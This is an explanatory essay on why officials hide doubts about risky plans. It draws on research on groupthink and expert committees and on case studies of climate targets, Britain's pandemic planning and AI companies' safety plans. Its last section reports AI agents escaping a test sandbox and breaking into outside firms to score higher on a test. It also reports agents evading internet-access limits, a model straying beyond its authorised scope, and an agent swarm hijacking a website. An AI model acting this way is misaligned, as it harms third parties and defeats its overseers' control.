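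Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* describes an experiment in which Damon Centola and colleagues put dissenters into groups that had already settled on a shared convention. They found a sharp tipping point. In one group of 20, four dissenters changed nothing, while in another, five converted everyone. This is good evidence that one extra person can matter a great deal. But the convention was arbitrary and nobody had a career at stake, so a leader can't use the result to work out how many advisers have to speak before the rest admit their doubts.

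### Why experts present a united front

Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, modelled a committee that decides on a project for the public. The members care about the project's value, but they also want to look well informed. Each has some private information, which they can share before voting. Visser and Swank found that such a committee will present a united front to the public, even if its members disagreed in private.

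Suppose, as a simplified example, that half of all experts are good and always judge a project correctly, while the other half guess. Two experts assess the same project. If outsiders learn that the two agreed, they should give each a 60% chance of being good. If they learn that the two disagreed, the figure falls to 33%, because two good experts would never disagree. Both experts therefore look better if they settle any disagreement in private.

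Visser and Swank also found that concern for reputation makes experts more inclined towards unconventional decisions, meaning those that looked unwise on the information everyone had at the start. Suppose good and bad projects are equally common, but bad ones do so much harm that a committee of two experts should go ahead only if both are in favour. Outsiders see only the decision. If the committee goes ahead, they can infer that the experts agreed, so the chance that each is well informed is 60%. If it refuses, the experts may have disagreed, and that chance is about 45%. Experts who want to look well informed are therefore tempted to approve a bold plan on mixed evidence. This holds only if outsiders have little else to judge the experts by, because they would learn more from an early success or failure.

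Publishing a committee's discussions doesn't necessarily reveal its members' doubts. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predicted that members who have to publish transcripts will hold private meetings beforehand. They looked for evidence in the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates and agreed in 1993 to publish full transcripts of its meetings after a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage reported in 2008 that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. This is better evidence than a laboratory game because real officials were making important decisions, though other changes in the 1990s may have contributed.

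### When the doubt itself disappears

Prendergast's worker, Kuran's citizens and Visser and Swank's experts all know what they think. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models how people might lose doubts they should have. The members of a firm or government work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it. They want the project to succeed, but they also care how they feel while they wait for the result. Each member can accept bad news and stop investing, or explain it away and carry on. Explaining it away keeps his hopes up but may lead him to keep investing in a project that fails.

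Denial spreads among colleagues only when it harms other people, because a person's willingness to face bad news depends on how his colleagues' optimism affects him. In a losing football team, teammates who refuse to give up improve his prospects, which makes the facts easier to face. If he works at a bank where colleagues keep buying bad mortgages, their optimism makes his prospects worse. He would have to face the damage they are about to do as well as the bad news itself, so he is more tempted to look away. If he does, and keeps buying too, he gives them the same temptation.

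Bénabou derives a condition under which the same group could settle into either shared realism or shared denial:

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − a)(−L)

H and L are the project's value after good and bad news, q is the chance of good news, and 1 − a is the share of each member's payoff that depends on the others. Suppose good news is 90% likely, H is 10 and L is −10. The left side is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the right side is 10 × (1 − a). Both outcomes are therefore possible once more than 20% of a member's payoff depends on colleagues, provided that members care enough about staying hopeful, but not so much that they would deny bad news whatever the others did. If good news were only 50% likely, the left side would be 10, and no degree of dependence would be enough. The danger is greatest in ventures that usually go well, occasionally go disastrously wrong and are hard to leave.

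Denial tends to spread from the top down. Workers can lose their jobs because of a deluded manager, while workers who try too hard do the manager little harm, so the workers have more reason to avoid thinking about her mistakes. Once people have committed themselves, a warning only makes them miserable, so they refuse to listen. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra. He argues that organisations should protect dissenters in advance, because people have less reason to deny bad news if they expect to hear it again.

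Bénabou cites a study of the American housing bubble, which found that mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts covering other industries, and slower to sell when prices fell. People who privately expected a crash would hardly have risked their own money this way. In laboratory experiments, volunteers adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news about how they ranked in intelligence or looks, but showed no such bias when the experimenters assigned the rankings at random. Bénabou acknowledges that nobody had formally studied this kind of denial across a whole firm or market.

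Historians would find few secret memos expressing doubt in an organisation like this, because the insiders' private estimates would have risen towards the official one. Whistleblower protection would also do little for insiders unless somebody still had doubts to report.

### Leaders who have little left to lose

A leader who knows the odds can still prefer a bad plan. Suppose a disaster is coming, and the leader will stay in office only if fewer than 200 people die.

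| Plan | Possible outcomes | Average deaths | Chance the leader keeps office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% chance of 400 deaths, 10% chance of 100 | 370 | 10% |
| Risky | 30% chance of 100 deaths, 70% chance of 900 | 660 | 30% |

The risky plan kills 290 more people on average, but it triples the leader's chance of staying in power. The public would choose the cautious plan if it knew these figures, so the leader has a strong motive to exaggerate the risky plan's chances of success. A leader who loses office only if more than 500 people die has the opposite incentive, because the cautious plan is certain to keep him in power.

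Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, and George Downs and David Rocke applied it to war in 1994. It makes sense only if 900 deaths are no worse for the leader than 400. Hein Goemans, in *War and Punishment* (2000), used this reasoning to explain why Germany's leaders raised their war aims in the First World War as their prospects worsened. They expected to lose power, and perhaps their lives, even after a modest defeat, so a total defeat would be little worse for them.

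Lyndon Johnson's escalation in Vietnam looks similar, but a politically secure president who believed that defeat would be catastrophic for his country would have made the same choice. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence about Johnson's motives, such as his fear of losing his domestic legislation.

### Manski's account of false precision

Charles Manski attributes unwarranted certainty to officials' and journalists' demand for exact figures, so his explanation doesn't require threatened leaders or vindictive managers. He likes to tell the story of an economist who offered Lyndon Johnson a range, to which Johnson supposedly replied that ranges were for cattle. Weak assumptions usually support only a wide range, so an analyst who wants an exact figure has to make strong ones. Under what Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility, stronger assumptions make the analyst's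 conclusions less believable.

Manski's main example is the Congressional Budget Office's March 2010 prediction that President Obama's health care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its analysts had to estimate how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond to a law that did not yet exist, but they gave Congress the single figure it wanted, without a range. Manski calls this conventional certitude, because everyone agrees to use the number as if it were exact, whether or not they believe it.

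Analysts can also contradict each other with equal confidence. In the 1990s RAND concluded that treating users was the most cost-effective way to reduce cocaine consumption, while the Institute for Defense Analyses favoured disrupting supply abroad. A National Research Council committee chaired by Manski found neither study sound enough to guide policy.

Manski points out that some official forecasters do publish ranges. The Bank of England began showing its inflation forecasts as fan-shaped bands of probability in 1996. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended dropping the charts because they conveyed little useful information and the public paid them little attention. Central bankers who state their uncertainty may therefore be more likely to be ignored than to anger the public.

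### Who really punishes doubt?

The public seems fairly tolerant of uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They showed some readers only a figure, on a subject such as unemployment or migration, and showed others the figure with a numerical range or a verbal statement that it was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly among those who saw the verbal statement. However, these figures were facts about the present, and a minister who gives her own plan a 40% chance of success is admitting something more damaging.

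In 11 studies with 4,806 people, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) asked participants to forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who confidently gave a range or a probability. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. An official can probably say firmly that a plan has a 30% chance of working without losing much respect.

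In five studies with 2,034 people, Jonah Koetke and colleagues (2025) found that participants considered scientists more trustworthy when the scientists were described as intellectually humble. Voters may not want the same humility from a leader in an emergency.

Advisers benefit most from false confidence when nobody can check it. Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) found that people distrusted confident advisers who were wrong, as long as they could easily see the advisers' results. When this information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. Advisers on an unprecedented threat have no past results on it to check, so they have a real incentive to overstate their confidence.

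Overconfidence can still backfire if contrary evidence appears. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults either a certain or an uncertain version of a government announcement about how well Covid-19 vaccines worked, then gave them conflicting information. People who had read the certain version lost more trust and more of their willingness to be vaccinated. The difference was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation on each measure (d = 0.34). In *When Evidence Changes* (2024), Charlotte Dries and colleagues also found that admitting uncertainty protected trust.

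Some of the harms that officials fear from candour are real. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) tested vaccine messages on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Compared with vague reassurance, openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Such candour would hurt an official responsible for this year's vaccination rate and help whoever has to run the next campaign. Experts also have some reason to hide their disagreements. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on how people react to scientific uncertainty. Error ranges and probabilities mostly had neutral or positive effects, while reports of disagreement among scientists were more likely to have negative ones.

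Voters can also discourage politicians from preparing for disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared disaster spending in US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Their data can't show why voters behaved this way, though many may not notice a disaster that does less harm. Whatever the reason, a politician gets little credit for paying for a backup plan, even if voters would have forgiven her for admitting that the main plan might fail.

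There is better evidence that people inside organisations are penalised for speaking up. Ethan Burris (2012) found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practices as worse performers than those who made supportive suggestions, and were less willing to back their ideas. Most workplace suggestions concern routine matters, so this is only indirect evidence about plans for a catastrophe. But Thiokol's engineers met similar hostility the night before the Challenger launch.

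Fear of disagreeing with colleagues is more often mistaken. James Westphal and Michael Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors of American companies and found that they tended to underestimate how many fellow directors shared their concerns about the company's strategy. This made them less likely to speak up, and poorly performing companies were more likely to keep their strategy as a result.

Correcting this kind of mistake can change what people do. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. The great majority privately said yes, and most underestimated how many of the others had agreed. The researchers then told half of the men the true figure. Of those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. A few months later,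 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives.

A leader could do much the same by polling advisers anonymously and reading out the results before they discuss the plan. If most of them had doubts, each doubter would learn that others shared his view. But a lone doubter would learn that nobody did, and might be even less likely to speak.

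## Climate targets and Covid-19 plans, 2009–2026

Climate change is one of the few threats for which large numbers of experts have been asked for their own estimates before the outcome is known. World leaders endorsed a limit of 2°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures in Copenhagen in 2009, and governments set that limit at the UN climate summit the next year. In the Paris Agreement of 2015 they promised to stay well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Since then, journalists have twice asked scientists who write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, how much warming they expect.

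### What climate scientists expect

Scientific American's *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021) reports the results of an anonymous survey that the journal Nature ran in October 2021, shortly before a summit in Glasgow. The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024) describes a larger survey by The Guardian.

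| | Nature, 2021 | The Guardian, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists approached | 233 authors of that year's report on the physical climate | 843 lead authors and review editors since 2018 |
| Replies | 92 (about 40%) | 380 (45%) |
| Expect the world to meet the 1.5°C limit | 4% | 6% |
| Expect at least 3°C by 2100 | About 60% | Almost half |

Almost 80% of respondents to the Guardian's survey expected at least 2.5°C of warming. Worried scientists may have been more likely to reply. But even if everyone who didn't reply expected less than 2.5°C, about a third of all the scientists contacted would still expect at least that much.

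Wynes, Davis and colleagues surveyed 211 IPCC authors more formally in *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*. Most respondents also doubted that the world would meet the Paris limits, though they were more hopeful that it would reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions in the second half of the century. Respondents tended to think their colleagues agreed with them, so those with extreme views thought they were closer to the average than they were.

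A week before Nature published its survey, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had projected 2.7°C of warming even if governments kept their promises. The scientists' private estimates were therefore fairly close to the public forecast, and both were well above the official targets. Yet when the IPCC released its report in August 2021, its scientists stressed that the world could still meet those targets. A scientist can honestly say this and still expect 3°C, because "could" refers to what would happen if governments acted.

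Most of the doubt seems to have been about politics. Almost three-quarters of the Guardian's respondents blamed a lack of political will, and 60% blamed corporate interests such as the fossil fuel industry. Henry Neufeldt, of the UN's Copenhagen Climate Centre, was convinced that the world had all the solutions it needed to limit warming to 1.5°C, but feared it would use them too late.

Scientists can give a climate target the same low chance of being met whether they mainly doubt the politics or the technology. Suppose one thinks governments have a 5% chance of making the necessary cuts, and the technology has a 90% chance of working if they do. Another puts these chances at 50% and 9%. Both estimate a 4.5% chance of meeting the target, but the first should want more political pressure and the second more research.

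The surveys can't fully separate these doubts, since someone who blames politicians may also distrust the technology. Nature's respondents specialised in the physical climate, so they had expert knowledge of how the planet responds to emissions but not of what governments would do.

### How models kept the targets within reach

Warming depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. Each temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit without exceeding the limit. By the early 2010s governments had used so much of the 2°C budget that staying within it would have required faster cuts than advisers had once thought feasible.

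Modellers could still show the target being met because they assumed that people would later remove carbon dioxide from the air. Most relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), in which farmers grow trees or crops that absorb carbon dioxide. Power stations then burn the plants, capture the gas and pump it underground.

Suppose, to simplify, that the remaining carbon budget is 800 billion tonnes and the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year. If emissions start falling immediately in a straight line, the world has 40 years to reach zero. If emissions stay level for 15 years first, only 200 billion tonnes are left and the world has ten years to reach zero. If a modeller assumes that people will later remove 400 billion tonnes, those ten years become 30.

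Later removal also looks cheap in these models. Modellers usually look for the least expensive way to meet a target, and they give future costs less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, spending $200 to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide in 50 years counts as about $17 today. The resulting plans therefore often rely on removals decades later instead of expensive cuts now.

Geden (2015), in *Climate advisers must maintain integrity*, traced how the deadline for emissions to peak moved. In 2007 the IPCC said that emissions must peak by 2015 to keep warming within 2°C. Its next assessment, completed in 2014, included scenarios that met the limit with emissions higher in 2030 than in 2014, as long as they then fell by 6% a year. Advisers had earlier assumed that cuts of more than 3% a year were not feasible.

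Oliver Geden, a German policy researcher who had worked in the planning units of two ministries, accused climate advisers of bending to political demand. He thought they felt they had to "be pragmatic or be ignored". An adviser who said the carbon budget for 2°C was used up would lose influence, while one who found a way around the problem would be welcome. This resembles Thomson's effectiveness trap, except that Geden's advisers kept their influence by supplying hopeful scenarios rather than staying silent.

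Geden also called it "scientific nonsense" to claim that time was running out for 2°C but the world could still meet the target by acting now. BECCS would need about 500 million hectares of land, one and a half times the area of India, and nobody had proved that carbon capture and storage would work on that scale. Some modellers assumed enough later carbon removal to double the amount people could emit.

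His dates are good evidence that modellers relaxed their assumptions as the old deadlines approached, but weaker evidence of motive, because he didn't identify any adviser who privately thought the scenarios unrealistic. Some experts had also expressed their doubts in public. *Betting on negative emissions*, a 2014 paper by Fuss, Canadell and colleagues, warned that BECCS was unproven and might become a dangerous distraction. When David MacKay, a former chief scientist at Britain's energy department, was asked whether it was realistic to expect the world to carry out large-scale removal, he answered, "No, not at the moment", according to Skeptical Science, because the negotiators in Paris had "completely ducked this issue".

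Modellers reply that governments asked them how the world could meet a target, and they answered that question. Wynes and colleagues explain that the IPCC uses scenarios to explore possible futures, without estimating how likely each one is. Ottmar Edenhofer, who helped lead its work on cutting emissions, compared scientists to mapmakers who leave the navigation to politicians. In Paris, governments asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C. Every scenario it published in 2018 that met this limit with little or no overshoot included removing about 100 to 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide during the century.

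The IPCC didn't always give governments what they wanted. When governments asked whether 2°C was an adequate limit compared with 1.5°C, the IPCC authors responsible handed the question back, saying the answer depended too much on ethics. Geden praised them for this.

The modellers' reply is a fair defence of their scenarios, but it doesn't fully answer Geden. A minister who hears that 2°C is "still possible" may take that as encouragement, much as Kennedy misread "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs. The IPCC disclosed its assumptions about carbon removal, but Geden complained that policymakers ignored the fine print. Modellers could have reduced the misunderstanding by also saying how likely they thought the removals were.

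### What the UN says now

In a message published in the United Nations' *With Costs Falling, Investments Rising, Renewables Are ‘Rewriting the Rules’ of Energy* (2025), UN secretary-general António Guterres acknowledged that the world would temporarily exceed 1.5°C of warming. In October 2026, UNEP reported more bluntly that the opportunity to meet the limit with little or no overshoot "has been lost", according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Overshoot means exceeding the limit and then bringing temperatures back down.

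In UNEP's most hopeful scenario, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Global emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but governments' latest pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15%. People would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to eight years of current emissions, and store it permanently, which UNEP isn't sure they can do.

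The 50% chance applies only if governments make the cuts. If there is a 10% chance that they will, the chance of reaching 1.5°C this way is about 5%. In Common Dreams' *'We Must Pull Out All the Stops'* (2026), Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, said of a return to 1.5°C, "This is possible". Her statement, like the IPCC's in 2021, could be true even if the odds are very poor. Hardly any of today's leaders will be in office in 2100 to be held accountable for the result.

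UNEP publishes forecasts alongside the goal. It projects 2.8°C of warming if current policies continue and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges. It also warned that the gap between countries' pledges and their policies appeared narrower largely because UNEP had stopped counting the American pledge after the United States left the Paris Agreement.

Supporters of the target worry that admitting failure will discourage people. Guterres insisted that "Overshoot is not surrender", as reported in The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). Climate Analytics, a research institute, complained in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that UNEP's separate report on overshoot, published in September, hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels. On that view, UNEP was right to be candid about the overshoot but should have spent more of the report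 on how to limit it.

### Britain's influenza plan

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic, and an international index published that year ranked it second. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that it had been ill prepared. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel people to testify and hand over documents.

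The Department of Health published Britain's only national pandemic strategy in 2011, after the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009–10, and never updated it. The strategy was for influenza, but officials thought they could adapt it to other diseases. They described this as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

The planners assumed that half the population might fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5% of those people would die. In the 2020 population, that would mean up to 837,500 deaths. They thought they almost certainly could not stop a new virus from spreading, so they aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. Hallett points out that when officials called Britain well prepared, they meant that it could manage this many deaths rather than prevent them.

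Influenza was a reasonable first guess because it had caused the big pandemics of the previous century, but the planners seem never to have tested the comparison in the way Neustadt and May recommended after 1976. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about including other diseases. In 2003 several countries had controlled SARS, another coronavirus disease, by tracing and isolating patients' contacts, without a vaccine or a rapid test. SARS was easier to contain than Covid-19 because patients seldom passed it on before they felt ill, but its control was still a reason to question the assumption that nobody could stop a new virus.

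Britain already used contact tracing and isolation against rare, dangerous infections such as Ebola. But this system could handle only small numbers of patients, and its new centres for airborne diseases normally had eight beds in total. Officials had no plan to expand it for a pandemic. Covid-19 spread too widely for this system to handle, and Britain's system for large outbreaks was designed for influenza.

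### What the exercises had shown

In February 2016 health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. They asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea's response and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody wrote the briefing paper.

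That October more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Ministers met the following February and asked for work on more radical ways to control transmission, but nobody mentioned the organisers' main conclusion. A new board took over the work and left the radical measures out of its plan.

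In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, the senior official for civil emergencies, warned the national security adviser of "a lack of resource committed to the programme". The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that learning the board existed had reassured him that everything was under control.

These documents show that officials' doubts before Covid-19 appeared were mostly about whether hospitals, care homes and mortuaries could cope with influenza. Far fewer people seem to have questioned the assumption that Britain could not stop a new virus. The Cygnus exercise could not have exposed this mistake, because it began in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic. No exercise in the United Kingdom tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

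Secrecy also prevented outsiders from spotting the weaknesses. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, didn't learn about Exercise Alice until 2022. Its chief executive said councils would have planned differently if they had known that quarantine might be important.

South Korea and Taiwan had learned more from their own outbreaks. After MERS, South Korea built a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly increase testing, and it detected and isolated Covid-19 cases in January 2020.

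### Groupthink or narrow questions?

Many of the inquiry's witnesses, including the former prime minister David Cameron and Chris Whitty, who succeeded Davies as chief medical officer, blamed groupthink. Hallett uses the word more loosely than Janis, to mean people in a group thinking about the same things in the same way. She found that advisers had too little freedom to dissent, and that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did too little to challenge it.

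A simpler explanation for much of the evidence is that the health department set the questions. Peter Horby, who chaired its committee on new respiratory viruses from 2018, said nobody expected or encouraged members to look beyond those questions. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the same committee, said officials' requests filled the agenda and left no time for "the unexpected". Members of such a committee can disagree freely about every question they are given and still miss a danger that nobody has asked about.

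The advice was also mostly biomedical, and no institution combined it with advice on how lockdowns might affect schools or the economy. Whitty said it would have been very surprising for scientists to propose a measure as drastic as lockdown between emergencies unless a senior politician had asked them to consider it.

Several officials and scientists defended the old arrangements. Jonathan Van-Tam, who had chaired the virus committee before Horby, said that answering the questions it receives "is how a government advisory committee should operate". George Osborne, who ran the Treasury until 2016, said as far as he knew no Western finance ministry had planned for keeping everyone at home for months, and that nobody had considered it possible until China did it. Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, said the department lacked the resources to write detailed plans for every contingency.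 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought it better to build general capabilities than to write a separate plan for each disease.

Vallance's argument supports Hallett's main criticism, because a testing system that could expand quickly would have helped against many diseases. Osborne's argument is a useful warning against hindsight, but it applies better to lockdowns than to quarantine, which officials had discussed in Exercise Alice. Hallett accepts that the Treasury could not have planned for everything, but thinks it could have compared the main economic options for a range of pandemics.

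Hindsight may also have affected the witnesses who criticised the plan. Hancock told the inquiry that the plan rested on a "flawed doctrine", but he had been responsible for it for about 18 months before Covid-19 arrived. Groupthink is a convenient explanation for former ministers and officials because it spreads the blame among everyone.

Hallett recommended regular national exercises and wanted governments to publish their findings within three months and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. This would make it harder for a government to forget an exercise the way it forgot Alice. She also wanted "red teams" of outsiders to challenge official advice. The experiments on devil's advocates suggest that these teams will be more useful if their members actually doubt the advice.

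### The cost of deciding late

The government largely abandoned the 2011 strategy when the pandemic arrived. On 16 March 2020 it advised people to limit their contacts, and a week later it ordered them to stay at home. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that officials had no guidelines for when to begin a lockdown and no clear idea of what it would achieve. Ministers had to settle these questions in a few weeks while infections were rising.

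Hallett's second report, on these decisions, came out in November 2025. She described the response of the UK's four governments as often "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). She thought Britain might have avoided a lockdown if the government had introduced voluntary measures, such as distancing and isolating people with symptoms, before 16 March (BBC News, *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*). She found that a lockdown had become unavoidable by the time ministers considered one.

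She also cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. That figure depends on how fast the virus was spreading and how much people had already changed their behaviour. Waiting a week would have multiplied infections by about five if they were doubling every three days, or by slightly more than two if they were doubling every six. The exact number of preventable deaths is therefore open to dispute, but a week's delay was bound to cause many.

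Officials could have shortened the delay by agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as the number of intensive care patients at which particular restrictions would begin. They would first have needed to study those restrictions, which the 2011 strategy gave them little reason to do.

### When an unlikely target is still useful

A climate target can do good even if hardly anyone expects to meet it. When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming. By 2025, current policies put it on course for about 2.8°C, according to Dawn's *World will overshoot 1.5°C climate goal, UN says*. Renewable energy also became much cheaper, so the targets don't account for all of the improvement. But they gave campaigners and officials a standard for judging national policies. A small overshoot of 1.5°C would also do much less damage than a large one.

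Officials need a realistic estimate of whether an emergency plan will work before they tell anyone to rely on it. A contact-tracing system built for a few hundred people does little good once thousands are catching the disease every day, and there may be no time to build a bigger one. However, officials can announce an ambitious target without expecting to meet it, as long as they make clear that it isn't a forecast.

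Carbon removal is more like an emergency plan than a target, because it has to work if countries emit more today in the expectation of removing the carbon dioxide later. UNEP estimates that every 200 billion tonnes of emissions adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. By that rough measure, failing to remove the 320 billion tonnes in UNEP's most hopeful scenario would leave the world about 0.16°C warmer. Even successful removal might come too late for some ice sheets and coral reefs.

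A target can also do harm if people mistake it for a forecast. An engineer designing a sea wall to last until 2100 needs to know how much warming is likely, and a wall designed for 1.5°C may be too low. The scientists in the Guardian's survey said massive preparations to protect people were now critical. A government can keep 1.5°C as its goal for cutting emissions and still build sea walls for 3°C.

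## Safety plans of AI companies and governments, 2023–2026

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The people who know these companies' safety plans best also have to carry them out, and many own shares in the company. Climate scientists who doubt the Paris targets, by contrast, are not responsible for meeting them.

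Their plans cover misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI systems more capable than people. Preventing loss of control depends largely on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Nobody has yet had to control a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, so no company has a record of doing it successfully.

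### What the companies planned

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy requires extra safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar policies. These thresholds are the kind of trigger that American officials lacked in 1976, but each company decides for itself whether its models have reached them.

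Companies also hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within four years. It planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use huge amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It admitted that success was not guaranteed but said it was optimistic.

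The team produced some useful research. In one experiment, it trained GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, on answers from a much weaker model. GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model, a modest sign that people might be able to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed insiders, that the team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised. The promise covered four years, so OpenAI could have said that the rest was still to come if it had not dissolved the team.

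OpenAI kept the idea after the team ended. It now aims, by March 2028, to build an AI researcher that can make progress on alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Under its 2023 timetable, OpenAI would have solved the alignment problem itself eight months before that.

Governments have mostly relied on voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

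### Promises and conduct in 2026

In its original policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training if it lacked the safeguards that a threshold required. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is hard to reconcile with the promise made in Seoul. It also weakens the commitment to pause in a close race, when a company is unlikely to have a big lead and a pause may matter most.

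In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a different promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he did not say what evidence would change his mind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei had explained neither why he thought Anthropic could build AI safely nor why he expected to notice if it couldn't.

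OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026, mostly after things had gone wrong. In July, a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training.

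On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, promised that the company would "slow or stop" work on systems it could not properly safeguard. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, the Wall Street Journal reported.

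These decisions slowed OpenAI down and probably cost it money, so they are better evidence of its intentions than Lehane's promise. Shelving Astra is the most encouraging of them, because OpenAI acted on a test result before releasing the model. But OpenAI alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. It has also been slow to disclose bad news. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* cites a Reuters report that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents, and that company officials kept the incident quiet.

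The clearest gap between public and private information comes from Anthropic. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. Meanwhile METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was examining Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. It reported on 5 November that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

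METR also compared the risk report that Anthropic had published in August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This finding is about the speed of progress, and doesn't show that Anthropic's staff privately expected its safeguards to fail. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting METR in.

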